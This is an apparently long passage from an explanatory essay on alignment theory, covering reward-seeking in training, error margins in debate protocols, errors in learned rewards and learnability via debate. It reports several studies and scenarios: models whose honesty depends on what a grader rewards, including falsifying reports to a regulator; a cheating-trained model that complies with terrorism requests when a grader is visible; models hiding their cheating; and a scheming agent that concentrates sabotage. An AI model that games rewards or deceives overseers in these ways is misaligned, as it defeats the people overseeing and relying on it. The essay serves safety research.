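A behaviour that starts in 1 per cent of answers takes over long before one that is twice as good but starts in 0.1 per cent. Once the common behaviour has spread, the better one has to compete with it, which reduces its advantage and slows its progress further. An ideal learner would choose the better behaviour however rare it was at the start.

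The formula is an approximation, but it has some empirical support. The Beam researchers fitted its constant to a single training run and found that the starting rate and the reward advantage together predicted changes in behaviour more accurately than the starting rate alone.

A related slowdown appears in theory even when the learner does not rely on samples. Softmax policy gradient adjusts a separate score for each action in each situation. It provably converges to the best policy when a table can hold all the scores, but in 2021 Li, Wei and colleagues constructed problems in which it takes exponential time. In practice, it can be impossible to tell a run that would eventually reach the optimum from one that never will.

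### Does more training produce an ideal learner?

Longer training might at least make a system pursue reward more consistently. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. They call a model reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is whatever scores its answers, such as a reward model in training or a monitor in deployment.

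Telling a model what its grader prefers is unreliable because the model may not believe it. The researchers instead trained two copies of each version of o3 on invented news articles, textbooks and academic papers that treated a claim about the grader as fact. One copy learned that the grader preferred a certain coding style and that OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. If the first copy used the style 70 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent, the gap in the grader's favour would be 40 percentage points. If training had only made the model more aware of the style, both copies would use it equally often and the gap would be zero.

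The gap tended to grow from early versions to late ones. But when the researchers set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap stayed small throughout. Training therefore made the model more responsive to the grader in particular, not to authority in general.

The late version's honesty also depended heavily on which behaviour it thought the grader rewarded, much more than the early version's did. This showed up in two tests. In one, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to complete its task. In the other, it faced penalties unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

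To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat for reward. For one coding style, the model's gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. They also trained models to flatter the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and on short programming tasks the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to flatter. The method seems to measure something real, though the evidence that the gap grows during training comes from a single run.

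The gap measures what a model responds to, not how much reward it fails to earn, so a growing gap does not show that the model was approaching the optimum. In one example, a user asked a late version of the model for a random odd number, while a stray block of data mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones. The model answered 4. If the real score depended on following the user's request, the model lost reward because it was seeking reward.

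A reward-seeking model may come closer to the best score across many tasks, which supports the first premise. But an asymptotic guarantee is useful only if the system behaves the same way after training, and a reward-seeking model may act differently when it thinks nobody is grading it. A model can also behave worse when it thinks it is being graded. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 experiment in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on tasks that were easy to cheat on. It cheated on similar tasks but still refused ordinary requests for help with terrorism. The researchers could get it to comply by telling it that a grader would score the answer and making the grader clearly visible.

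### Why reward-seeking might spread

Several groups now try to predict which traits training will strengthen. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for quantifying training pressures, so that researchers can test arguments that had mostly been qualitative. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Under this equation, if each answer's score for a trait stays fixed, the average score changes by the covariance between an answer's score and the factor by which training multiplies that answer's probability.

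Suppose a model gives four equally likely answers, two of which flatter the user. An update multiplies the probabilities of the flattering answers by 1.4 and 1.2, and those of the others by 0.8 and 0.6. The share of flattering answers rises from 50 to 65 per cent. This rise of 0.15 equals the covariance between whether an answer flatters and the multiplier it receives. The calculation does not depend on why the update favoured those answers. They may have received more reward because they were correct, in which case flattery spread only because it happened to accompany correctness. Reasoning about what the best policy would do does not reveal such a change.

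Reward-seeking can raise the score on many different tasks, an advantage most traits lack. *Physics of RL* explores this with a toy model in which reward-seeking reasoning competes with habits that earn reward without any thought about it. In this model, reward-seeking can win even if it is very rare at the start, provided that training is varied enough. The variety needed roughly follows a power law in the initial rarity. The model's result agrees with the trend in o3, but Højmark and colleagues did not change how varied the training was, so their experiment does not test whether variety explains the trend.

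### Turner and Christiano on suboptimal training

The experiments also bear on a dispute about whether we should reason from the optimum at all. In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that reward is not what a trained agent aims for. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. An agent rewarded for leaving a maze needs to tell exits from walls, but it doesn't need to represent the reward itself. We therefore can't conclude that training will produce a reward-seeking policy just because such a policy would score best.

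Replying in the comments, Christiano agreed that gradient descent won't find optimal policies and that trained policies probably don't purely optimize anything. But he argued that if one policy scores better than another, that is a strong reason to expect training to favour it, and that anyone who expects otherwise should name the particular failure that would prevent it. He added that because real reward signals are imperfect, an agent that understands the world well will often score higher by choosing whatever it expects to earn reward than by trying to complete the task as intended.

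Turner answered with an example in which exploration fails. Suppose an agent has learned to collect raspberries, worth 1 each, and could enter a maze to reach a blueberry worth 100. If it foresees that eating the blueberry would change its goals and lead it to collect fewer raspberries, it may avoid the maze. Training then can't reinforce getting the blueberry, because the agent never does it. Another commenter found this odd, since an agent that can predict how reward would change it should also be able to predict the reward, and go for the blueberry. Turner's supporters could reply that an agent can predict a reward without wanting it.

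Christiano's demand for specific failures is reasonable, and the experiments supply some. KataGo seldom met opponents in training that would have exposed its weakness, language models rarely learn from answers they almost never produce, and common habits can crowd out better ones. It is less clear that any of these failures protects against reward-seeking. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about how developers train and grade them, so they are likely to consider what the grader would reward at least occasionally, and training can strengthen what they already do. Højmark and colleagues' results give some support to this concern. Redwood Research combines the two views in a model of selection, in which a pattern of thought spreads if it leads to behaviour that gets the pattern reinforced, but its spread also depends on how likely it was to begin with.

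Christiano's more recent view is less hopeful about what training finds. According to the introduction to Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he believes that current methods produce models that pursue high scores, and that models sometimes respond to penalties for cheating by cheating more cleverly. Models could also avoid the penalty by no longer cheating, but hiding the cheating may be a smaller change to what they already do.

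## How much error can a guarantee absorb?

Trained systems do not reach the optimum, so a useful guarantee has to cover policies that are only near-optimal. How close to optimal they must be depends on the margin, which is the minimum reward a policy loses each time it departs from the desired behaviour.

### From lost reward to wrong answers

Suppose each wrong answer loses at least *m* compared with the best available policy, and nothing the policy does elsewhere makes up for the loss. If a fraction *p* of its answers are wrong, it loses at least *p* × *m* on average. A policy within α of the optimum loses at most α, so:

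share of wrong answers ≤ α/*m*

With a margin of 0.1 and an α of 0.001, at most 1 per cent of answers are wrong. If the margin is zero, a wrong answer can score as high as a right one, and even a learner that reaches the exact optimum could be wrong every time.

The condition about offsetting losses can fail. A network of limited size might answer one rare kind of question wrongly because doing so frees capacity for the others. The best available policy would then give some wrong answers, and a policy close to it could give them too.

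Margins also vary between cases. In the off-switch game, deferring was better by 4 in one case and by 0.1 in another. A bound based on the smallest margin can be useless. Suppose 99 per cent of questions have a margin of 0.1 and the rest have a margin of 0.0001. With an α of 0.001, the smallest margin limits the share of wrong answers to 1,000 per cent. Assuming that the policy gets all the low-margin questions wrong gives a tighter limit. Those questions add 1 percentage point, and applying the bound to the rest adds at most 1 more, so the total is at most 2 per cent.

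A stricter kind of approximate equilibrium would rule out rare errors. In the usual kind, a player can make a very bad move as long as the player does so rarely. *Query Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2013) focuses on "well-supported" equilibria, in which players use only moves that earn within α of the best reply. If α is smaller than the margin, wrong answers never occur. An ordinary approximate equilibrium can be converted into a well-supported one, with an error of order √α in a two-player game. But the conversion requires players to drop their bad moves, so a developer would have to know which answers were bad, and a developer who knew that would not need debate.

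### The margin in prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a bound of this type for the protocol in which Alice argues and Bob estimates probabilities. Alice answers more than 1 − 5ε of questions correctly if the equilibrium error is below ε/ρ^(*d*+1), where ρ is the stability of her arguments and *d* is the depth of the debate. The bound also requires that, on nearly all questions, Alice can answer every sub-claim and her argument is stable.

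The margin here is the opening reward, which is at most 1/ρ^(*d*+1). A good enough Bob keeps Alice's gains in the later rounds close to zero, so only the opening reward depends on whether her answer is right. Measured in units of this margin, the 5ε has three sources:

- 2ε covers the questions on which one of the two conditions fails.
- ε covers the limits on Bob's computing power.
- 2ε covers imperfect training, because Alice and Bob may each fall short by α.

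Perfect training would remove only the last of these. With a permitted equilibrium error of ε = 0.01, the theorem guarantees 95 per cent correct answers. To guarantee 99 per cent, a developer would have to reduce ε to 0.002.

Payoffs in this game run from −1 to 1. The table shows how close to equilibrium training must come when ε = 0.01.

| Stability ρ | Depth *d* | Margin | Permitted equilibrium error |
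|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10 | 0.012 | 0.00012 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.0039 | 0.000039 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.00024 | 0.0000024 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.00000024 | 0.0000000024 |

The earlier example of 60 favourable drug studies out of 90 has a ρ of 4, and a majority vote over three true sub-claims has a ρ of 1.5. Stability matters a great deal in deep debates, where the error tolerance is about 50,000 times larger at a ρ of 1.5 than at 4.

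The margin shrinks with depth because a dishonest Bob can spread an error across many sub-claims. Suppose the right answer is yes, but Bob gives it a probability of 60 per cent, which is 40 points too low. With ρ = 4, he can stay consistent by making each sub-claim 10 points too low, each of their sub-claims 2.5 points too low, and so on. After five levels, his error is only 0.04 of a point when a human judges it. For the resulting penalty to exceed his initial gain, the last reward must be over 1,024 times as large as the first. The protocol makes it 4,096 times as large, and since the last reward is at most 1, the first must be tiny.

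A small margin also allows few exceptional questions. For ρ = 4 and *d* = 5, each of the two conditions may fail on only about 1 question in 410,000. An honest Alice could lose a whole point on such a question, as much as she earns in opening rewards on 4,096 others. This requirement might be looser if Alice could recognize these questions, because she could then call all of Bob's probabilities "about right", which earns nothing in the later rounds but also risks nothing.

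Bob's task grows too. The proven upper bound on his computation includes the factor (ρ^(*d*+1)/ε)², which is about 170 billion at a depth of 5, though a real Bob might need far less computation.

### Could training detect so small a margin?

Training estimates gradients from a sample of debates whose payoffs vary at random. If the payoff of a single debate has a standard deviation of 0.5, the average over *n* debates has a standard error of 0.5/√*n*. At a depth of 5, a policy that always answers correctly may earn only 1/4,096 more than one that never does. This difference equals two standard errors after about 17 million debates. At a depth of 10, the number rises to about 18 trillion. The last 1 per cent of errors are harder to correct because they change the average payoff by only a hundredth as much. At a depth of 5, it takes about 170 billion debates for their effect to equal two standard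 errors.

Reducing the noise would help, but multiplying all the rewards by 4,096 would not, because the noise would grow by the same factor. For example, the protocol draws random outcomes from Bob's probabilities, and a developer could instead give Alice the average reward over those outcomes. Randomness from the choice of questions, Alice's choices and the final judgement would remain.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues are more optimistic, writing that training needs on the order of ρ^*d* debates, about 1,000 here, before it gets a useful signal. That is plausible if most debates have payoffs near zero and a few have large ones, since a single large payoff then stands out. If every debate is noisy, the number needed grows with the square of 1/margin.

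*Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (2025) proves a lower bound of the same form for a different task, learning an equilibrium from records of expert play. In the worst case, getting within α of an equilibrium takes on the order of *C*/α² examples, where *C* is larger if the records rarely include the situations that matter. A network can generalize from one question to many similar ones, so neither this result nor the calculation above proves that debate training must fail. But a developer can't assume that ordinary training would respond to a reward difference of this size.

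### Random checks and repeated runs

In Li and colleagues' protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy, and Bob needs only a fixed rule for picking sub-claims at random. For prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that he stays close to his best reply.

A better solution concept does not by itself give Alice a stronger training signal, because honesty can be dominant by a very small margin. One run catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*, which is 1 in 1,024 for ρ = 4 and *d* = 5. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, the margin is about 0.00098, only four times the margin in prover-estimator debate.

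A developer can increase the margin by basing each reward on several runs and paying Alice only if she wins them all.

| Runs per reward | Margin | α that limits wrong answers to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00098 | 0.0000098 |
| 100 | 0.093 | 0.00093 |
| 1,000 | 0.62 | 0.0062 |
| 4,700 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |

Each run requires one human judgement. Li and colleagues' lower bound for black-box judgement implies that any checker that is right 99 per cent of the time needs at least 1,000 judgements on a tree of this kind.

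However, the signal is cleaner than in prover-estimator debate. An honest Alice with stable arguments never loses, so a single loss exposes a lie, and a lying Alice takes about 1,024 runs on average to lose. But this advantage depends on a reliable judge. If the judge gives the wrong verdict in 1 per cent of runs, an honest Alice loses 1 per cent of the time and a lying one may lose only 1.1 per cent. It then takes about 47,000 runs to separate the two rates by two standard errors. Rewarding Alice only for 4,700 straight wins would also fail, because an honest Alice would almost never win that many in a row.

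The single-prover method in *How to Avoid Debate* can still require exponentially many checks for deep arguments, because these tend to tolerate a smaller fraction of errors. If the result of a computation survives errors in any small fraction of the human judgements, the number of judgements to check is roughly proportional to one divided by that fraction. It also grows in proportion to the number of stages at which questions depend on earlier answers. In the drug example, overturning the majority takes errors in 15 of 90 studies, or one sixth. If each study's reliability rests on a similar majority, and so on for five levels, errors in one judgement out of 7,776 can be enough to overturn the conclusion.

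### What an average leaves open

Suppose a developer can guarantee that at most 1 per cent of answers are wrong. In a million answers, up to 10,000 could be wrong, and the developer would not know which. The errors could be scattered at random or concentrated in the answers that matter most.

Li and colleagues' guarantee covers every question, but it applies to the protocol and does not give a worst-case guarantee for a trained network. A network that always lies about one question in a million loses almost no reward, so near-optimal training can fail to remove the lie.

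To protect individual answers, the developer has to keep checking them after training. Because Bob's rule is fixed, 4,700 runs catch a wrong answer with 99 per cent probability no matter how badly Alice's training went, though poor training would make her less useful. Checking the answers to a million questions would take 4.7 billion judgements, so in practice a model would have to replace the human judge.

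Low regret has the same weakness as a low average error. In *Unifying PAC and Regret*, Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017) point out that a regret bound does not distinguish a few severe mistakes from many small ones. A total regret of 1,000 over a million medical treatments could come from 1,000 disasters that add 1 each, or from a million side effects that add 0.001 each. Dann et al. also prove that a learner with the best possible regret can keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as these become rare enough.

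Ordinary PAC guarantees limit the number of mistakes above one chosen size, but allow slightly smaller ones on every attempt. Dann and colleagues therefore propose a "uniform" version that limits the number of mistakes of every size at once, and give an algorithm that achieves it in problems small enough to write out as a table. With ten states, two actions and ten steps per attempt, each step worth up to 1 point, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound allows about 200 million attempts that fall short by more than 0.1, but only about 80,000 that fall short by more than 5. This guarantee is more informative than a regret bound, but it does not prevent an early disaster.

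A bound on the average error rate can be enough when no small group of errors does much harm. Buhl and colleagues assume the worst about each error, then estimate how many bad actions an AI research agent would need to sabotage a project. Their sketch sets out the calculation but gives no figures. For example, if the agent takes 1,000 actions per project and 1 per cent of them are bad, the average project contains ten bad actions. If sabotage takes 30 and errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more in one project is about 1 in 5 million.

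But a scheming agent would choose where to make its errors. It could behave perfectly on two projects and take 30 bad actions on the third, and its error rate would still average 1 per cent. A bound on the average alone therefore allows the agent to sabotage up to a third of all projects. Buhl and colleagues try to prevent this by resetting the data centre between projects and continuing to train the agent during each one. They concede that copies of the same system might coordinate without communicating.

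Long use does not reduce the average loss from the remaining errors either. The low-stakes bound on total loss over *T* decisions is *s* × *k* × √*T*, where *s* is the maximum loss per decision and *k* is the retraining delay. This bound assumes a perfect training objective. For an objective that leaves an error rate of ε′ even at equilibrium, Buhl and colleagues suggest adding a term *s* × ε′ × *T*. With *s* = 1, *k* = 100 and ε′ = 0.01, both terms equal one million after 100 million decisions. After that the new term is larger, and the bound on average loss per decision never falls below 0.01.

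### Errors in the reward

So far α has measured the distance from the optimum of a correct reward, but the judge may also be biased. If the average score for any answer can be wrong by up to *b*, a right answer may score *b* too low and a wrong one *b* too high, so the margin falls from *m* to *m* − 2*b*. With *m* = 0.1, *b* = 0.02 and α = 0.001, the limit on wrong answers rises from 1 to 1.7 per cent. In prover-estimator debate with ρ = 4 and *d* = 5, a bias of 0.00012 in Alice's average payoff would remove the whole margin.

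Developers usually know how well a learned reward matches human labels on a sample, but they seldom know a limit on its error for every possible answer. In 2024 Fluri and colleagues showed that a learned reward with low training error can still lead to a policy with high regret. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics of this kind of training, likewise concludes that accuracy on unseen comparisons does not guarantee good behaviour. Optimization changes which answers the model gives, and it favours those that the reward overrates.

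*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. A good answer is worth 0 and a bad one −1, but an automated judge scores bad answers at +1. The original model gives a bad answer one time in 1,000, so the judge's mean squared error is only 0.004. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by *e* raised to the power of β times its score, where β is the strength of optimization, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

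| Strength β | Share of bad answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 10 | 96% |

They also prove a general limit, where regret is measured by the true reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model:

regret ≤ (β/2) × coverage factor × variance of the reward error

The variance is measured on the answers experts have labelled. The coverage factor is the largest factor by which any answer's probability could exceed its share of those labelled answers, under the trained model or others between it and the ideal one. In the example with β = 10, bad answers become about 957 times as common, so a small average error can do great damage. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives a similar amplification factor. A low reward error therefore guarantees low regret only if the labelled answers cover what the trained model will produce.

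One response, from Dandapanthula and colleagues, is to sample and label answers that an optimized model might come to favour. Suppose the example has 1,000 different bad answers and each expert label corrects the judge on only the answer labelled. By their theorem, about 20,000 well-chosen labels are enough to correct every error with 95 per cent probability. Even 1.8 million labels on the original model's typical answers would probably leave over 20 per cent of the trained model's answers bad. Their method also reduced reward hacking in experiments on clinical notes and flattery. But the theorem assumes that the true reward lies within a known distance of the judge's, which developers typically can't verify. It also assumes that training reaches the exact optimum for its strength β, so it too relies on an ideal learner.

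Another response is to optimize less. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) study rewards that correlate with the true goal under a system's original policy, as average speed might with smooth traffic. In simulations of traffic, pandemic policy and blood sugar control, and in language-model training, optimizing such a reward without restraint gave worse results than the original policy. They prove that a penalty for departing from that policy guarantees a minimum improvement in the true reward, and that the penalty can be weaker when the correlation is stronger.

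Developers usually use the KL divergence as the penalty, which grows with the logarithm of how much more common an answer becomes. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend the chi-squared divergence, which grows in direct proportion. In the example with β = 10, the KL divergence is 6.4 and the chi-squared divergence is 914, so the chi-squared penalty punishes a surge in rare answers much more heavily. The penalty protects by keeping the policy away from the optimum of its training reward, whereas an asymptotic guarantee needs training to get as close to that optimum as possible.

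More optimization can do harm even without further training. In best-of-*n* sampling, a model writes *n* answers and keeps the one that the learned reward rates highest. According to *Privacy Without Regret* (2026), regret can grow in proportion to the reward error times √*n*, ignoring logarithmic factors. Raising *n* from 100 to 10,000 increases the chance that the chosen answer beats an ordinary one on the learned reward from 99 to 99.99 per cent, but it can make regret under the true reward ten times larger.

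Collecting more data does not correct the learned reward if people's judgements measure something other than the true reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a system that must pass through a state with negative reward to reach one with positive reward. People rate the first state highly because of where it leads, so the learned reward assigns it a high value in itself. The optimal policy for the learned reward then stays in that state forever. With one choice of the example's parameters, this policy earns a true reward of −1 per step, while the truly optimal policy earns 0.5.

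Some reward errors prevent training from getting close to the optimum. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyses a case where a bad answer is common at the start of training and scores above the model's average but below the best answer. An ideal learner would still choose the best answer, but policy-gradient training can stall near the bad one.

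## If both debaters learn to play well, do they learn the right answers?

The error bounds for debate concern how close two debaters come to the best play under a given judge, not how they learn what the judge will accept. In training, debaters start without knowing which arguments work, and they see only the verdict after each debate. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (November 2026), Lechner, Pathak, Sabato and Urner treat this as a learning problem. They think an AI system's main advantage over people may be facts it has learned about the world rather than computing power. By contrast, Chen and colleagues, and Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan in *The Hidden Game Problem* (2025), assume fixed payoffs that an oracle can search, so their debaters don't need to learn the judge's rule.

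### Learning from verdicts alone

One debater, the proposer, defends an answer and the other, the responder, attacks it. Each round has four steps:

1. The environment poses a question with two possible answers.
2. The proposer chooses an answer.
3. The debaters take turns giving arguments for and against it.
4. The judge announces which answer the debate supports.

The judge follows a fixed rule. The debaters know only that it belongs to a given set of possible rules. Under every rule in the set, each question has exactly one answer that a proposer can defend successfully whatever the responder says. This is the right answer, and the proposer makes a mistake whenever it chooses the other one.

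In ordinary online learning, the learner makes a prediction and then sees the right answer. Debaters see only a verdict, which also depends on how well they argued. A proposer can win with a wrong answer if the responder misses the decisive objection, or lose with a right one by defending it badly.

### Low regret limits mistakes

A round is irrefutable if the proposer chose the right answer and arguments that win against every possible reply. A responder that knew the judge's rule would still lose these rounds, so the learning responder's regret is its number of losses minus the number of irrefutable rounds. A proposer that knew the rule would never lose, so the learning proposer's regret is its number of losses.

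Suppose there are *T* rounds, of which *U* are irrefutable. The proposer makes no mistakes in irrefutable rounds, so it makes at most *T* − *U* mistakes in total. Exactly one debater loses each round, so the two debaters' losses add up to *T*. Therefore:

mistakes ≤ *T* − *U* = proposer's losses + (responder's losses − *U*) = sum of the two regrets

For example, suppose the proposer loses 30 of 1,000 rounds, and 950 of its 970 wins are irrefutable. The proposer's regret is 30 and its opponent's is 20, so the proposer made at most 50 mistakes.

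This bound holds for any debaters, including neural networks, but it does not show that training will make the regrets low. A developer can count the proposer's losses, but to calculate the responder's regret, they would also have to know which of the proposer's wins were irrefutable.

### When every strategy counts as optimal

In much of the earlier theory, each debater minimizes its losses instead. Lechner and colleagues use a small example to show that this can fail badly if "optimal" means having the lowest possible worst-case loss.

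The debaters face the same yes-or-no question every round. The proposer supports its answer with argument A or argument B, and the responder replies "yes" or "no". One of the arguments is decisive, meaning that if the proposer uses it, the judge gives the right answer whatever the responder says. If the proposer uses the other argument, the judge repeats the responder's reply. The debaters know these rules, but not which answer is right or which argument is decisive.

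The proposer picks one of four combinations of answer and argument at random. It keeps using that combination until it loses, then discards it and picks another at random. The right answer with the decisive argument never loses, and on average 1.5 of the other three come before it in a random order. The proposer therefore has at most 1.5 losses in expectation, and no strategy can guarantee fewer.

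Suppose the right answer is yes and A is decisive. The table compares a responder that always repeats the proposer's answer with one that always contradicts it.

| Proposer's choice | Verdict if the responder repeats | Verdict if the responder contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, with A | Yes: proposer wins | Yes: proposer wins |
| Yes, with B | Yes: proposer wins | No: proposer loses |
| No, with A | Yes: proposer loses | Yes: proposer loses |
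| No, with B | No: proposer wins | Yes: proposer loses |

Against the repeating responder, a proposer that starts with "no, with B" wins every round with the wrong answer. The proposer starts this way a quarter of the time, so it makes at least *T*/4 mistakes on average. The exact average is *T*/3 + 1/6, because a proposer that starts with "no, with A" loses once and then has a 1 in 3 chance of switching to "no, with B". The proposer loses an average of only 1/4 of a round over the whole run, so its win record looks excellent.

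Against the contradicting responder, the proposer loses with every combination except the first. It loses 1.5 times on average, so its average number of mistakes is at most 1.5. The exact average is 1 mistake, because one of the three losing combinations contains the right answer.

The repeating responder counts as optimal because the criterion is worst-case loss, which is the same for every strategy. A proposer might make every round irrefutable, and the responder would then lose all *T* rounds whatever it did. The criterion therefore rates useful and useless responders equally. Regret leaves out the rounds that nobody could have won. The contradicting responder has a regret of zero, while the repeating one can have a regret of *T*.

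A defender of debate can fairly reply that developers train a responder on the debates it wins and loses, not on its worst-case loss. In this example, contradicting never does worse than repeating, and it does better whenever the proposer uses B. The responder can't change whether the round is irrefutable by the time it speaks, so the reply that minimizes its chance of losing that round also minimizes its regret. Ordinary training would therefore push it towards contradicting, provided it sometimes tried that. The example is a stronger objection to theorems that assume worst-case optimal debaters than to debate training.

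### Opposed and cooperating debaters

Regret can fail as an objective too. A second example has one special question and an endless supply of ordinary ones. The debaters know the answer to every ordinary question is no, but they don't know the answer to the special one.

For each ordinary question, one of two arguments is decisive, and the proposer cannot know which. If it picks the wrong one, the responder can make it lose. The special question is much easier, because the judge gives the right answer whatever the debaters say.

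If every round brings a new ordinary question, the proposer loses half of them on average, so no strategy can guarantee an expected regret below *T*/2. A proposer can guarantee *T*/2 by answering no to ordinary questions with a random argument and guessing at random on the special question. If the special question comes up every round, this proposer ignores verdicts that reveal the answer and makes *T*/2 mistakes on average. Two debaters who cooperate to minimize mistakes would make at most one, because they would learn the answer from the first verdict.

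Lechner and colleagues' proof supports a weaker conclusion than their claim that opposed debaters cannot learn in this case. Another proposer could guess at random the first time the special question came up and then repeat the judge's answer. Its worst-case expected regret is also at most *T*/2, and it makes at most one mistake on the special question, so opposed debaters can solve the problem. But worst-case regret on the ordinary questions is so high that a proposer can also meet the criterion while ignoring easy information.

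### The cost of a fallible judge

Lechner and colleagues next study cooperating debaters whose judge sometimes gives the wrong verdict. They define the debate learning dimension, *d*′, as the lowest number of mistakes that cooperating debaters can guarantee they won't exceed with a perfect judge and without randomizing. The debaters achieve this by counting, for each rule that fits the verdicts so far, how many mistakes they would have made if that rule were the true one. They then choose the answer and arguments that minimize the worst-case total of past and future mistakes.

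Now suppose an adversary can change up to *k* verdicts. Another example, with a single yes-or-no question and 4*d*′ possible arguments, shows how harmful this can be. If the right answer is no, the judge always says no. If it is yes, one of the arguments is secretly decisive, and the judge says yes only when at least one debater uses it.

With a perfect judge and *d*′ = 10, there are 40 arguments. The debaters can test two per round, so they need 20 rounds to test them all. If their answers alternate between yes and no during the search, they make at most 10 mistakes.

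If the adversary can turn 100 yes verdicts into no, the debaters need 101 tests to rule out an argument. The search can then take 2,020 rounds and cause 1,010 mistakes, so the debaters may be wrong half the time even though the adversary changes at most 5 per cent of the verdicts. Lechner and colleagues prove that every strategy for this problem makes on the order of *k* × *d*′ mistakes in the worst case.

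Wrong labels do far less damage in ordinary online learning. In *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension*, Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) prove that the best achievable number of mistakes is *k* plus a term of order √(*kL*) + *L*. Here *k* is the number of labels that the best available rule gets wrong, and *L* is the number of mistakes the best non-randomizing learner makes in the worst case when all the labels are right. If the learner in the last example saw an answer after every round, *L* would be 1, and with *k* = 100 the bound would be about 111 mistakes, ignoring constants.

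The difference arises because nearly every label is evidence about the right answer, so a few false ones do limited damage. In the debate example, only tests of the decisive argument produce useful evidence, and the adversary can save its changes for those tests.

The damage is never much worse than this. Lechner and colleagues give a strategy that makes at most 16 × *k* × *d*′ mistakes on average for any set of rules with a finite *d*′:

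1. The debaters run 4*k* copies of the best learner for a perfect judge.
2. In each round, the majority of the copies chooses the answer.
3. One copy, picked at random, chooses the arguments, and only that copy learns the verdict.

Each changed verdict spoils at most one copy, so at least 3*k* of the 4*k* copies remain unspoiled. When the majority is wrong, at least 2*k* copies are wrong, and at least *k* of these are unspoiled, so the randomly picked copy has at least a 1 in 4 chance of being both wrong and unspoiled. Each copy can be picked while wrong and unspoiled at most *d*′ times, so this happens at most 4*kd*′ times across all copies. The majority is therefore wrong at most 16*kd*′ times on average. With *k* = 100 and *d*′ = 10, the limit is 16,000 mistakes.

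Random errors can also do great damage. In another of their examples, random arguments lead a perfect judge to the right answer three times in four. The debaters can follow the majority of past verdicts and expect fewer than nine mistakes in total, however long they continue. But if a random third of the verdicts are corrupted, and corrupted verdicts are always wrong, only 3/4 × 2/3, or half, of all verdicts are right. The verdicts then contain no information about the right answer, and the debaters are wrong half the time.

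A lower rate of random error is far less harmful. If 10 per cent of verdicts are corrupted in the same way, 67.5 per cent are still right. The same calculation then gives fewer than 17 expected mistakes, even though the number of corrupted verdicts grows without limit. The harm therefore depends mostly on whether the judge's errors fall where the debaters need evidence.

Human judges' errors are unlikely to be random. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) tests whether deliberate rhetorical strategies give one side an advantage when the right answer is known, and points out that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognizes the flaw. Irving and colleagues suggested a majority vote among several judges, but this would not remove a bias that most of them shared. Developers could also give less weight to verdicts that judges are unsure of, since *Humans Correct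 Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that judges who were highly confident after a debate were more reliable.

### Could developers train debaters to cooperate?

All these guarantees concern abstract learners that know every rule the judge might be following and can work out the consequences of each. Gradient descent does neither. Nobody has calculated *d*′ for the rules that human judges might follow, and if it is infinite, no finite guarantee is possible. Even a small *d*′, like a regret bound, can't be used to predict when the mistakes will happen. But the guarantees cover the worst possible sequence of questions. Developers usually draw training questions from a stable source, and a network can generalize between similar ones, so real debaters might learn faster.

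Lechner and colleagues suggest that training cooperating agents might be a promising alternative to adversarial debate. But their cooperating debaters minimize mistakes, and a developer cannot reward that directly without knowing the right answers. The developer can reward debaters based on the judge's verdict, but that is a poor reward for them to share. If both earned a point whenever the judge accepted the proposer's answer, the responder in the two-argument example would do best to repeat that answer, and the pair could earn full reward forever while being wrong. Opposing rewards give the responder a reason to contradict the proposer.

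*AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* argues that even a small departure from opposing rewards can discourage criticism. Suppose a debater has a 50 per cent chance of winning if it stays silent about a flaw, and so expects 0.5 points. Pointing out the flaw would raise its chance to 55 per cent if the judge could follow the argument, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the judge would be too confused to decide. If confusion counts as a draw worth half a point, the debater expects 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.545 points from pointing out the flaw, so it does so. If both debaters lose whenever the judge is confused, it expects only 0.495 points and stays silent.

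Experiments do favour cooperation between language models that follow instructions. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two models with different answers look for the exact point on which they disagreed, and let either adopt the other's answer. A weaker model judging difficult expert-level questions was right 62.1 per cent of the time after this process, compared with 49.2 per cent after standard debate. But Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and they say a dishonest model would cause similar problems for both methods. An alignment argument can't start from that assumption, because it is supposed to establish that the models are honest.

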